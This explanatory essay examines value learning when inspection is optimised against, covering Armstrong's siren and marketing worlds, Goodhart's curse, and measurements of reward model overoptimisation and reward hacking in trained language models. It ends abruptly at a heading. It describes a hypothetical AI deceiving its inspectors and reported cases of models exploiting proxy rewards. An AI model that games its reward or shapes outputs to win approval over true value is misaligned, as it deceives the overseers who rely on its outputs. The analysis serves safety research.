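# Value Learning When the Inspection Process Is Being Optimised Against

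## The inspection problem and the argument that raised it

In value learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system infers what people value from evidence, such as their choices, ratings or statements, and then acts on what it has inferred. The alternative is for programmers to write the goal down by hand. *Motivated Value Selection* (Stuart Armstrong, 2015) gives the usual argument against hand-coding, which is that it is very difficult to code values directly into an agent and a mistake may have severe consequences. Other researchers had therefore suggested that an agent learn its values during development, much as children do.

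Learning does not remove the need for judgement. People care about far more than they can show through their behaviour, so the system has to predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx (2025), a philosopher at the University of Michigan, calls this the value generalization problem. He thinks it can be solved, arguing that human values have a rational structure that lets a system infer some values from others. But somebody still has to notice when such an inference is wrong.

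The inspector is whoever or whatever does the noticing, which could be a person, a group, a trained model, or people working with AI tools. The inspection criteria are everything that determines the inspector's verdict, including the inspector's values, ways of looking, follow-up questions, measures and instruments. Suppose a health authority asks an AI system for a plan to reorganise a hospital. An official reads the plan, checks the projected waiting times, asks two questions and gives a verdict, which is to approve it. The plan's true value is how good its results are by the standard the inspection is meant to track, presumably patients' health in this case. A plan that treats people faster and a plan that discourages the sickest patients from registering can both shorten the measured wait. If neither of the official's questions is about registration, both plans get the same verdict.

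This gap may do little harm when the plans come from a colleague who is trying to help, but it matters much more when they come from an optimiser, meaning any process that selects outputs, plans or policies because they score highly. If *V(x)* is the true value of a plan *x* and *I(x)* is the inspector's verdict on it, the optimiser returns the *x* with the largest *I(x)* without using *V*. The chosen plan therefore has high true value only if *I* and *V* happen to agree on it.

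### Inspection in current training

The commonest arrangement of this kind today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to shape the language models behind chat assistants. A model first produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. From many such comparisons the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will choose. It gives each answer *y* to a request *x* a number *r(x, y)*, and the standard rule turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

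P(the rater prefers *y₁* to *y₂*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r(x, y₁)* − *r(x, y₂)*]))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that the rater picks either one is 50%. When one answer leads by 2, the predicted probability that the rater picks it is about 88%. Training adjusts *r* so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developers then train the original model to produce answers that score highly under *r*, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

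In this last stage the language model trains against the reward model *r* rather than the raters themselves. The reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in used as the target of optimisation, and a high score may not mean a good answer, for two reasons. The reward model can mispredict the rater, and the rater can misjudge the answer, for instance by taking a confident falsehood for the truth. More comparisons reduce only the first error, since a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

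### Christiano's idealised inspector

The argument that inspection fails against a strong optimiser predates the use of RLHF in chat assistants. It began as a reply to a far more ambitious scheme. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values by pointing to them instead of stating them. *Indirect normativity* (2022), an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives the example of pointing to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the Arbital wiki, uses the same idea to define the utility of a world *w* as how good its author would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

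*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tries to make a definition of this sort exact. Its two main parts are a mathematical description of a particular person's brain and an idealised computer with unlimited memory and running time. A brute-force search finds the description by picking out the model that explains data from brain scans. The definition then gives the emulated person use of the computer for as long as they like. They might first make themselves comfortable surroundings, then create a community of colleagues, then run simulations of whole worlds. The process eventually outputs a number, which the AI aims to maximise. The people inside can simulate the AI and choose the number based on what it does.

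The AI only has to reason about the result of this computation, which would be impossible to run. Similarly, a reader of the definition doesn't need to simulate a century of anyone's thought to be fairly sure that the process would disapprove of torture. Christiano was motivated partly by timing. In his short summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation* (2012), he wrote that under the threat of catastrophe it made sense to hand the philosophical work to someone with more time. He claimed only that his proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences, and he did not recommend building it.

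Readers of the summary focused their criticism on the emulated person. They worried that someone alone with unlimited computing power might grow resentful, procrastinate forever, or drift by seemingly harmless steps into stimulating their own pleasure. Christiano agreed that the person's values could shift under these conditions. He noted that someone who discovered they existed only in a hypothetical might well revise their view of how much hypothetical people matter.

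A more pointed question was whether the AI could influence the person whose output defined its goal. If the emulated person reasons about the AI, the AI might behave in ways that lead the person to output a number that is easy to maximise. Another reader answered that the process should take no input from the AI. Christiano partly agreed, but expected the people inside the process to reason about the AI once they were capable enough, because that was how they would control it. Choosing a different person does not remove the difficulty, because a judge has to examine the AI's conduct to respond to it, and examining it gives the AI a way to influence the judge.

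### Armstrong's argument

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Armstrong, 2014) develops this exposure into a general argument. It begins with a thought experiment about a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. Its makers have confined it so tightly that it can only design possible futures, each with a plan for bringing it about, and show them to people. If they approve of a future, the plan runs exactly as described. The AI does all of this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which futures to present.

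Such an AI would present a siren world, a possible future that looks irresistible to the inspector and hides something terrible. Armstrong allows that it might use crude attacks on the brain, such as sequences of coloured flashes, but it would not need them. In the version he thinks would work on him, the future at first looks complicated, wrong and rather frightening, with a hint of something more behind it. The longer he looks, the better he seems to understand his own idea of a worthwhile life, including parts he had never put into words. Each doubt he resolves further convinces him that the AI has understood him. The suffering is hidden at a level of complexity that no human mind will reach. Careful study doesn't protect him, because it is how the AI persuades him.

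The argument behind the story has four steps.

1. The inspection criteria are far simpler than the futures they judge.
2. Some possible futures satisfy the criteria and are terrible.
3. A strong enough search, ranking futures by the verdict, finds such futures.
4. So inspection fails against a strong search, unless the criteria already include a good solution to the problem of value.

Solving the problem of value means saying what is good precisely enough for an optimiser to pursue it. The exception in the conclusion is therefore of little use, because people who had such a solution would not need inspection to supply one.

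Premise 1 is hard to deny. An inspector who learns the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions can sort futures into at most 2¹⁰⁰ groups, or about 10³⁰. A planet's worth of matter could be arranged in far more ways than that, so enormous numbers of different futures must share the same set of answers.

Premise 2 does not follow from this alone, because simple criteria are good enough when the quantity being measured is simple, or when the unchecked features depend reliably on the checked ones. A kitchen scale, for example, is far simpler than a bag of flour but still weighs it correctly. The premise also requires that human values depend on many features of the world, some of which can go badly wrong while everything the inspector examines stays in order. Most writers on the subject, including Armstrong, accept this, but it is a substantive claim about values, and much of the argument depends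 on it.

Armstrong states a weaker and a stronger version of premise 3. In his opening summary, he says there is a non-zero chance that siren worlds will seduce people during an unconstrained search. Later he claims that a search across all possible futures would at some point find siren worlds, and that people who took the time to inspect them would be taken in. He doesn't quantify how strong a search has to be for this to happen. He recommends weaker searches, such as one that settles for any acceptable future, because he thinks they would usually miss the dangerous cases.

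### Search without a hostile designer

Armstrong's argument does not depend on the evil AI he uses to introduce it. If a superintelligence could design a siren world, then that world is already among the possible futures, whether or not anyone ever designs it. A search through all possible futures would come across it and rank it highly because the inspection would judge it favourably, even if nothing in the search intended harm.

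Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had described a mechanism that makes such outcomes more than a remote possibility. His wiki page *Edge instantiation* (2016) proposes that, for most goals people might formalise or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the space of solutions and looks bizarre to the people who set the goal. His standard example began with Bill Hibbard's proposal to use pictures of smiling people to train an AI to make humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system with that goal would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If each face uses an amount of matter *m*, a stock of matter *M* makes *M/m* faces, so the largest number requires the smallest *m* that still produces something that counts as a smile. Yudkowsky credits the AI researcher Stuart Russell with the general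 observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

Edge instantiation makes the result predictably strange, because maximising itself pushes towards extreme solutions, whereas an ambiguous instruction would only make the result unpredictable. Yudkowsky says this depends on two assumptions. The first is that a capable optimiser will not pursue what its makers intended unless they build it to. The second is that human values are complex. If they were very simple, people could write them down in full, and the most extreme solution would be the best one. Armstrong's premise 2 also requires that human values be complex.

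Adding checks is a natural response, but it doesn't change the procedure, which still returns the highest-scoring future among those that pass. It only changes the inspection criteria, which by definition include every check in use. Armstrong imagines a summary score as a first filter, then a deeper automated examination, then a brief look by a person to make sure nothing has gone stupidly wrong. The search then selects for futures that pass the summary and the examination and charm the person.

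Yudkowsky's page gives an example in which someone asks an agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to use four buckets of water. The agent's score rises with the amount of water, so it floods the workplace. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which build more agents, and they flood the workplace. The rule blocked one extreme solution, but the new highest-scoring option was another extreme solution just outside what the rule forbade.

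Filters can still be useful. A check that is harder to fool than to satisfy honestly removes more bad futures than good ones, and a reviewer who asked about patient registration would have caught the bad hospital plan. But Armstrong's point means we can't measure safety by counting checks, because ten checks can all have the same blind spot, and a strong search is good at finding it.

### Marketing worlds

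Armstrong himself raises an obvious objection. A siren world has to contain both its horrors and a vast apparatus for hiding them, while a good world needs no such apparatus. Being happy seems easier than being miserable and flawlessly pretending to be happy. Good futures may therefore greatly outnumber disguised bad ones, and a search that took the top scorer, or picked at random among the top few, would be more likely to find a good one.

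Armstrong replies that good futures must outrank marketing worlds as well as worlds that hide evil. A marketing world is a possible future optimised only to win a favourable verdict from the inspector, with no malice in it and no reason to be good. He expects such worlds, rather than good ones, to fill the top of the ranking. People who are really happy do not spend their days announcing it in case someone is watching, but a world selected for the verdict would contain as much announcing as the inspector responds to. He describes this effect as a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what it measured once it becomes a target.

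Armstrong also framed the point as a contest between two superintelligences. One looks after a population of independent, happy people without coercing them. The other controls a population of puppets that can do anything and appear to feel anything, and no outside observer can tell that they are puppets. Both superintelligences know the scale on which an observer will rate them, and Armstrong asks which will score higher. The puppeteer can stage anything the free people would do of their own accord, and much that they would not. Its best score is therefore at least as high as its rival's, and the two are equal only if the free people already behave in the way the observer rates highest.

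The reply answers the objection as stated, since counting disguised horrors no longer decides the question. But it shows only that a marketing world has no reason to be good, not that it is bad, and Armstrong says only that it may well be terrible. How bad the top-ranked worlds are depends on how much winning the verdict and being good compete for the same resources. If faking a result takes more resources than achieving it, the highest-scoring world may have actually achieved it. The contest obscures this possibility by assuming that the puppets take no resources and can't be detected.

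### Replies in 2014

In the discussion under the post, Christiano objected that the argument did not apply to his proposal. His definition used brute-force searches to find descriptions of physics and of human brains, not good worlds. He also saw no reason to make the search more powerful than the process that evaluates its results. He was right about what the searches in his definition were for, but nothing in it stops the emulated person from searching for good worlds once they have an unlimited computer. His second point is central because Armstrong assumes, in premise 3, that the search is more powerful than its inspector. If the inspector's strength could grow with that of the search, the conclusion would no longer follow.

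Yudkowsky agreed in a comment under Armstrong's post, saying this was why he had never considered one form of indirect normativity viable, in which the good is specified as what a human would think of a world when looking at it through a defined window. His own alternative was coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. The comment adds no new argument, but it shows that someone who had worked on the question for years had considered and rejected the approach.

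Another participant found the setting too remote to worry about, since nobody can search through universes. Armstrong answered that people might soon ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result, and approve or disapprove. That is much closer to how people use AI systems now, and in RLHF people inspect something smaller still, a single answer on a screen. The argument applies to these smaller objects only if its premises hold for them. The facts that make a paragraph of text true or false, and the effects of acting on it, can be vastly more complex than its reader, even though the paragraph itself is not.

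The same participant suggested that the trouble was overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its data. Armstrong thought the word close but wrong, because the system may have fitted its target very well, but the target is to have people approve of its choice instead of to make a good one. The participant then restated the difficulty for value learning itself. If people teach a system by labelling some examples good, the physical facts of the labelling accompany every one of those examples, so the system cannot tell from the sample alone whether to pursue goodness or the label.

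### Three questions about a verdict

Whether inspection works is really three questions, and evidence on one of them settles little about the others.

Where the truth comes out later, researchers can test whether the verdict tracks true value in ordinary cases. They can take outputs that nobody selected for their scores and compare the verdicts with the results.

Armstrong's argument concerns whether a verdict still tracks true value when an optimiser has chosen the output for that verdict. Accuracy on typical outputs does not settle this. A rater who is right about 95% of typical answers would still be wrong about some 50,000 in a million. If the answers the rater most overrates score above the best honest ones, a search for the highest score among the million will return one of those 50,000.

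Armstrong writes as if futures were good or terrible before anyone inspected them, so that the inspector's verdict has one value to track. But the inspector in his siren world seems to gain a deeper understanding of goodness, and we need a further standard to call this corruption rather than learning. Indirect normativity proposes judgement under ideal conditions as that standard. On this view, true value is itself the verdict of a wiser inspector in better circumstances, and somebody still has to say which changes to the inspector count as wisdom.

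## What hard search does to an imperfect judgement

Even an inspector whose mistakes are unbiased will tend to overrate whatever a search picks out. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains it using auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus a random error. The bids are right on average, but the highest one usually comes from someone who erred upwards, so winners tend to overpay. Choosing the option that the inspector rates highest has the same effect, because an option can get a high rating through high value or through an error in its favour.

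A simple model shows how much of a chosen option's verdict is true value and how much is error. Let *V* be an option's true value, *E* the inspector's error, and *U* = *V* + *E* the verdict. Suppose *V* and *E* are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since the two have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of a given verdict, so the expected true value of an option with verdict *U* is *U*/2.

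An optimiser now draws 1,000 options and returns the one with the highest verdict. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. The verdict is the sum of two such quantities, value and error, so its standard deviation is √2 and the top verdict averages 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58. On average, the chosen option is worth half of that, about 2.29. The other half is error, although the errors across all 1,000 options average zero.

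Anyone who took the verdict literally would be disappointed, but they would still have chosen well. The chosen option has an expected value of 2.29, compared with 0 for the average option, and no other option among the 1,000 has a higher expected value. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with the general observation that when a measure and a goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the highest measurement is still the best strategy.

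The curse distorts the choice itself when the inspector judges some options less precisely than others. In Arbital's example, all the estimates are unbiased. Five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The best-looking good action will seem to be worth about $12, and there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the bad actions will look even better.

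A decision-maker who knows how noisy each estimate is can correct for this by lowering high estimates towards what is normal for such options. In the first model, the right correction is to halve the score. But the correction needs accurate assumptions about the options and the noise, and a wide search will also turn up the options for which those assumptions are most wrong. Yudkowsky coined the term Goodhart's curse for this problem in a powerful AI that optimises an estimate of human values. When the AI searches for high *U*, it finds the places where *U* exceeds *V*.

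### A rare option that fools the inspector

The normal model contains nothing like a siren world, where a very high verdict goes with a very low value. Suppose, then, that one option in 10,000 is deceptive, with a verdict above that of any honest option and a true value of −10. The search draws *n* options independently and returns the top scorer. The chance that it draws no deceptive option is 0.9999ⁿ, in which case the result is as good as before. Otherwise the result is worth −10. The expected true value is therefore

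0.9999ⁿ × (expected value of the best-scoring honest option) − 10 × (1 − 0.9999ⁿ)

For 1,000 draws this comes to 0.905 × 2.29 − 10 × 0.095, or about 1.1.

| Options drawn | Top honest verdict | Its true value | Chance of drawing a deceptive option | Expected true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 1.1 |
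| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 63.2% | −5.3 |

The best stopping point is at roughly 200 draws. Beyond it the verdict on the chosen option keeps rising while its expected value falls.

Testing the inspector on ordinary options would give almost no warning of this. Without deceptive options, the correlation between verdict and value is 0.71. If each deceptive option has a verdict of 20, including them lowers the correlation only to 0.68, and a test on 1,000 random options has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. *CriticHack* (2026) makes the related point that, for real reward models that judge robots from images, low prediction error and good rankings on a fixed test set are poor guides to what happens after optimisation.

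The result depends on the deceptive option outscoring every honest one. If its verdict were only 4, the chance of choosing it would stay below 2% for every *n*, because a small search would rarely find it and a large one would usually find an honest option that scored higher. Armstrong's puppeteer represents the opposite assumption, that an impostor can always match the best honest score.

In both cases, the effect of more search depends on how the average true value of options changes with the verdict. A wider search tends to select options with higher verdicts. This helps if average value keeps rising with the verdict, but if average value starts to fall at some point, searching beyond that point does harm.

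This can happen even when the rare option isn't a disaster. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible answers, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The first two each appear 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The third has a superficial feature that raises its reward, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the worst answer ranks first. Random answers average 0.74 in acceptability. Choosing the highest-reward answer out of four raises the average to 0.84, because the search mostly replaces the second answer with the first. Choosing from 100 lowers it to 0.47.

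*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a similar result for optimisers with much greater reach. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy over outcomes leads to catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. The paper also acknowledges that most recorded cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives have been benign.

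### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

A measure can fail under selection for several different reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimiser's curse. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

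In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the relationship observed in ordinary cases no longer holds. One example is an instrument that reads low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Someone who used its readings to learn how wind speed relates to damage would be wrong about the strongest winds.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on a measure instead of only selecting by it. For example, students with high marks have usually learned more, but changing their marks doesn't teach them anything.

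In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure to pursue its own goals. In a familiar story, which may not be true, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Armstrong's original siren world is adversarial, since a hostile AI designs it. If a search with no designer finds the same world, or a marketing world, the case is extremal. In ordinary futures, people who look happy mostly are happy, but this link is least reliable in futures selected for how happy people look. If an AI instead builds a marketing world, for example by coaching people to announce their happiness, it changes the measure directly, which is a causal effect. Manheim and Garrabrant would also call this a cobra effect, because the AI's makers gave it the incentive. The label therefore depends on how a world came about as well as on what it contains.

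The kind of error affects which repairs can work. Discounting high scores deals with regressional error when the noise is well understood. Correcting extremal error requires evidence from the extreme cases. An adversary will take a published repair into account when planning. The boundaries between the kinds are not sharp, however. In a comment under *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim said that the adversarial kind was less clear than the others and needed more work.

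### Heavy and light tails

According to Arbital, nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) supplies some of them. In its analysis, much depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than every exponential function e^(−*tx*) with *t* > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

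They ask whether the usual safeguard in RLHF, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, can keep reward errors in check. Developers measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new and old models give to the same outputs. Taking the best of *n* samples produces a divergence of about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

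With heavy-tailed error, a model can gain a great deal of score for almost no drift. Suppose it shifts a small probability *c*/*t* onto outputs whose error exceeds *t*. This raises the average score by at least about *c*, and the cost in nats is roughly

(*c*/*t*) × log[*c* / (*t* × P(error > *t*))]

Let *c* be 10, and suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³, a heavy tail. The required KL divergence is about 0.15 nats when *t* is 1,000 and about 0.0003 when *t* is one million. If the chance is instead e^(−*t*), the divergence is close to 10 nats at both values of *t*, because outputs with larger errors become rare too quickly for it to shrink.

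When the error in the score is heavy-tailed, there are models with an arbitrarily high average score that behave almost exactly like the starting model and are no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although in their theorem optimisation only fails to gain anything. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. They prove a similar result for a search that accepts anything scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of value, the expected value of the accepted options returns to the average over all options as the threshold rises.

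The opposite happens if the error is light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit. The expected true value of the best model then grows without limit as the penalty for drift weakens.

The inspector's error must be independent of value, and an inspector who is right on average at every level of value may still fail this condition. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which value is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero elsewhere. An option can score 10 by being worth 10, which is a ten-standard-deviation event. An option worth 1 needs an error of 9, which is only four and a half standard deviations. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore mediocre options with lucky errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average value of these top scorers approaches 0 as the score rises. The correct limit appears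 to be 1, because among the options subject to error, those worth close to 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. With either limit, average value stops improving while the score continues to rise.

They sampled rewards from two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of tail real reward models have. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not search all possible sequences, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

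### The first scaling laws

The standard measurements of this effect in language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to track true value as optimisation increased, but having people judge outputs at every stage would have been too expensive. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised answers against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

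They optimised by best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one, and by reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward *R*, measured from its starting level:

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly they give way to losses. Both constants differ between the two methods. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it successfully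 up to *n* = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation against them could go further before the gold reward fell. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. According to an OpenAI article, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-*n* sampling would need an *n* of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

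The fall is also evidence about the kind of error in the proxy. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then reward answers that are far too long. Kwa and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, and light-tailed independent error would not produce a fall, so they suspect that high error and low value occur together.

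Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment leaves out every case in which a human rater misjudges an answer, because their gold reward is correct by definition. They also did not expect adversarial effects, because they thought their GPT-3-generation models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might break down for more capable systems.

### Measurements since then

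Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide one. In their model, the gain in gold reward over the starting model can be at most

σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the spread of gold rewards, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. The first limit reflects how strongly the optimiser can select, and the second reflects how much has been learned from the comparisons. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses, and there is no evidence that any other response is better than average. The smaller limit applies, so letting *K* grow much beyond log(*pM*) adds risk without increasing the achievable gain.

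Because of the logarithm, more data raises the second limit only slowly. If every comparison were relevant to every request, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only a little over a third. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, choosing among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 test requests. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57% for a straight line in *M*. A curve in log *M* did almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They have not yet tested this growth with human raters or by training a language model against the proxies.

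Other work has found the same rise and fall without a conventional reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the pattern when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In a model trained on medical questions and tested on a different set, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%.

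In some recent cases there is no initial improvement. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studies a legal reasoning model on questions with known correct answers, so true value can be measured without another model's rating. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 4. The answers had become longer, with more citations and more legal phrasing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simpler failure, in which the language model exploited a reward model that overrated apologies so persistently that training collapsed.

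Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh judgements as the outputs change. In Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold reward, if the constants stay the same across rounds. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from ten to twenty. Retraining does not reduce the regressional part of the error, which α represents in the formula. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that retraining slows overoptimisation but with diminishing gains.

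### When harder search stays harmless

Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy still ranks outputs correctly, so choosing the top scorer from a larger sample cannot lower the expected true reward. The paper also reports a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimisation can make the true reward rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. Which pattern occurs depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the outputs that optimisation favours.

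A proxy can also be safe because its scores properly account for uncertainty. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the ideal proxy assigns each response its expected gold reward given all the comparisons so far. A response that nobody has compared gets only the average score, so a wide search won't find inflated scores among unexplored responses. On average, the chosen response's gold reward equals its proxy score, however extensive the search. This guarantee requires correct assumptions about how rewards vary and how the comparisons arise, as does the discount for the optimiser's curse.

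Much practical optimisation also happens on the rising part of the curve. OpenAI reports that with WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, people preferred the result significantly more often when it was the best of only four answers. The best of 64 did better than the version trained with reinforcement learning. In the rare-deception example, too, searching over 100 options gives a better result than searching over 10, even though the deceptive options are already present.

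However, telling whether a search is still increasing true value requires a measure of true value that the search has not been optimising. Gao and colleagues had one because they built it, and the legal questions came with correct answers. In Armstrong's setting, the only measure available is the inspector's verdict, which rises both before and after true value peaks.

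## How exact the inspection criteria would have to be

Armstrong's conclusion does not apply to criteria that already include a good solution to the problem of value, so it matters a lot how good that solution has to be. If a rough solution were enough, developers could test a system against what they know of human values, correct the worst mistakes and deploy it.

Yudkowsky thought a rough match to human values would not be enough. In *Value is Fragile*, an essay from January 2009, he argued that a future without a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". Losing a single part of human values could have this result. For example, minds that kept everything except boredom might spend eternity repeating one highly optimised experience.

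Something can be complex without being fragile. Yudkowsky's wiki page *Complexity of value* (2016) defines complexity by how much information an AI's preferences would need to contain for the AI to act well without consulting people again. A digital photograph takes millions of numbers to store, but changing a few of them does no visible harm. Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024) describes fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead to importantly different outcomes under extreme optimisation. He thought neither the familiar examples nor the abstract arguments showed when this claim holds. Formal models give a partial answer.

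### A test before deployment

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models researchers who test an agent and then deploy it to optimise the world. *X* is the set of possible states of the world. For each state *x*, *f(x)* is its true value and *g(x)* is the value the agent assigns to it. The researchers cannot make *g* identical to *f*, but they can enforce a proxy condition, which limits how much the two may differ. They deploy any agent whose *g* meets the condition.

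The proxy condition serves as the inspection criteria. It gives inspectors an advantage that no real inspection would, because it compares *g* with *f* itself, and nobody can write *f* down or infer it from people's behaviour alone. If a bad agent passes, the cause is the differences between *g* and *f* that the condition permits, not the researchers' values.

After deployment, the agent's optimising power *k* grows. At *k* = 0, every state keeps its original probability. As *k* increases, the expected value of *g* never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where *g* is maximal. Cross and colleagues call *g* catastrophic if this drives the expected value of *f* to its lowest possible value, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimiser of this kind the agent uses. They call it η-catastrophic if the expected value of *f* ends at η or below.

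In the simplest model, the world has finitely many states, each with a value from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). The proxy condition allows *g* to differ from *f* on at most a fraction β of the states. If *f* is not constant and no state is perfect, a catastrophic *g* can pass exactly when β ≥ 1/|*X*|, where |*X*| is the number of states.

The proof sets *g* to 1 on the worst state and leaves it equal to *f* everywhere else. The two functions differ on only one state, but that state is now the agent's favourite. Any β below 1/|*X*| rules this out by permitting no disagreement, so only *f* itself can pass.

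Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Each switch can send a train straight on or make it turn. Turning slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | True value *f* | Agent's value *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

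This agent agrees with the researchers on three settings out of four, so it passes any test with β of at least 1/4 and then crashes the trains. A network of 30 such switches has about 1.07 billion settings, so β would have to be smaller than one in 1.07 billion to fail an agent that is wrong about only one of them. Researchers who compared *f* and *g* on a million random settings would have about a 0.1% chance of trying the one on which *f* and *g* differ.

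### When some states are perfect

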